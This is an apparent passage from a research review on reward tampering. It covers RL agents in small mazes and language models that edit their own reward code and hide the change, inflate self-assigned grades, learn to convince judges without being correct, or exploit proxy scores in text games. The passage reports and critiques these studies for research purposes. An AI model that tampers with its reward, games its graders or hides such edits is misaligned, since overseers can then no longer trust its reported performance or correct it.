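Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an almost random agent presses often enough to keep its needs low and collect nearly the whole 0.75. The frequent small changes in drive may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with the tampering action, 79 reached the goal at least once, but few learned to do so reliably.

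Without tampering, the agent earns intrinsic reward for steps towards the goal through its needs to grasp and open. After a press, those needs are near zero, so picking up the key earns almost no intrinsic reward. This would explain why the intrinsic reward stopped helping, but not why the agents did worse than those trained on the task reward alone.

Some DoorKey agents failed in a second way, which didn't involve the tampering action. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the same need. With normalisation, none did this at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. This didn't benefit the agents either, because their other needs went unmet. In KeyCorridor, only one of 80 agents without the tampering action was still picking up the key repeatedly at the end of training, and it solved the task anyway.

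The evidence comes from two small mazes and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer didn't vary PPO's incentive for random behaviour. This gap is important because the failed policies were almost random. The comparison with the best policy came after the experiments and assumed a view of the whole maze, while the agents saw only a 7 by 7 patch. The software also missed door events during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the task.

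Metoyer registered predictions in advance, though the dates are self-reported. Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed. The study didn't test a curiosity reward that the agent could reset, such as one based on a visit count it could erase. The cap might not apply to such a reward, because resetting it would make every familiar place count as new again.

### Language models that set or influence their grades

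A language model can tamper more directly if it can edit files or grade itself. In an early experiment in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded flattery and then more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then let it edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven. A model without this training never tried in 100,000 trials. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a private space to plan, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

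In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, set their own reward by grading their answers from 0 to 1. Suppose honest work yields a reward of at most r per step, with r below 1. A model that always gives itself a 1 gets a return of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A model that answers honestly once and then maximizes its reward gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so its return is lower by at least 1 − r. Unlike Metoyer's reward, the maximum grade is available again at every step.

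On summaries, self-grading raised the reward to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92, and still by about 0.55 when the models graded themselves but the researchers ignored the grades, so more than half of the gap doesn't require an incentive. The accuracy measure, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary can score low on it, so the summary results may look worse than they are. In the sentiment task, where answers are either right or wrong, the average grade exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 under self-grading.

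A model that can't choose its grade freely may still learn to fool its grader. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Zhou had suppressed step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller with reasoning. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before grading, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%.

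Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave models a text version of the tomato garden. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 points for tomatoes that looked watered but 3.4 for tomatoes that were actually watered, so it probably used the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned 5.0 on both measures. The prompt didn't state the goal, and the highest possible score for apparent watering was about 55, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5-mini was deliberately deceiving itself.

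They trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on a boat race, but not in the garden. In the race, the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned about 22 points, although completing laps would have earned about 50. As in Metoyer's mazes, the learned behaviour earned less reward than the intended behaviour would have. A small bonus for more random choices changed nothing, and a large one made the models' output incoherent.
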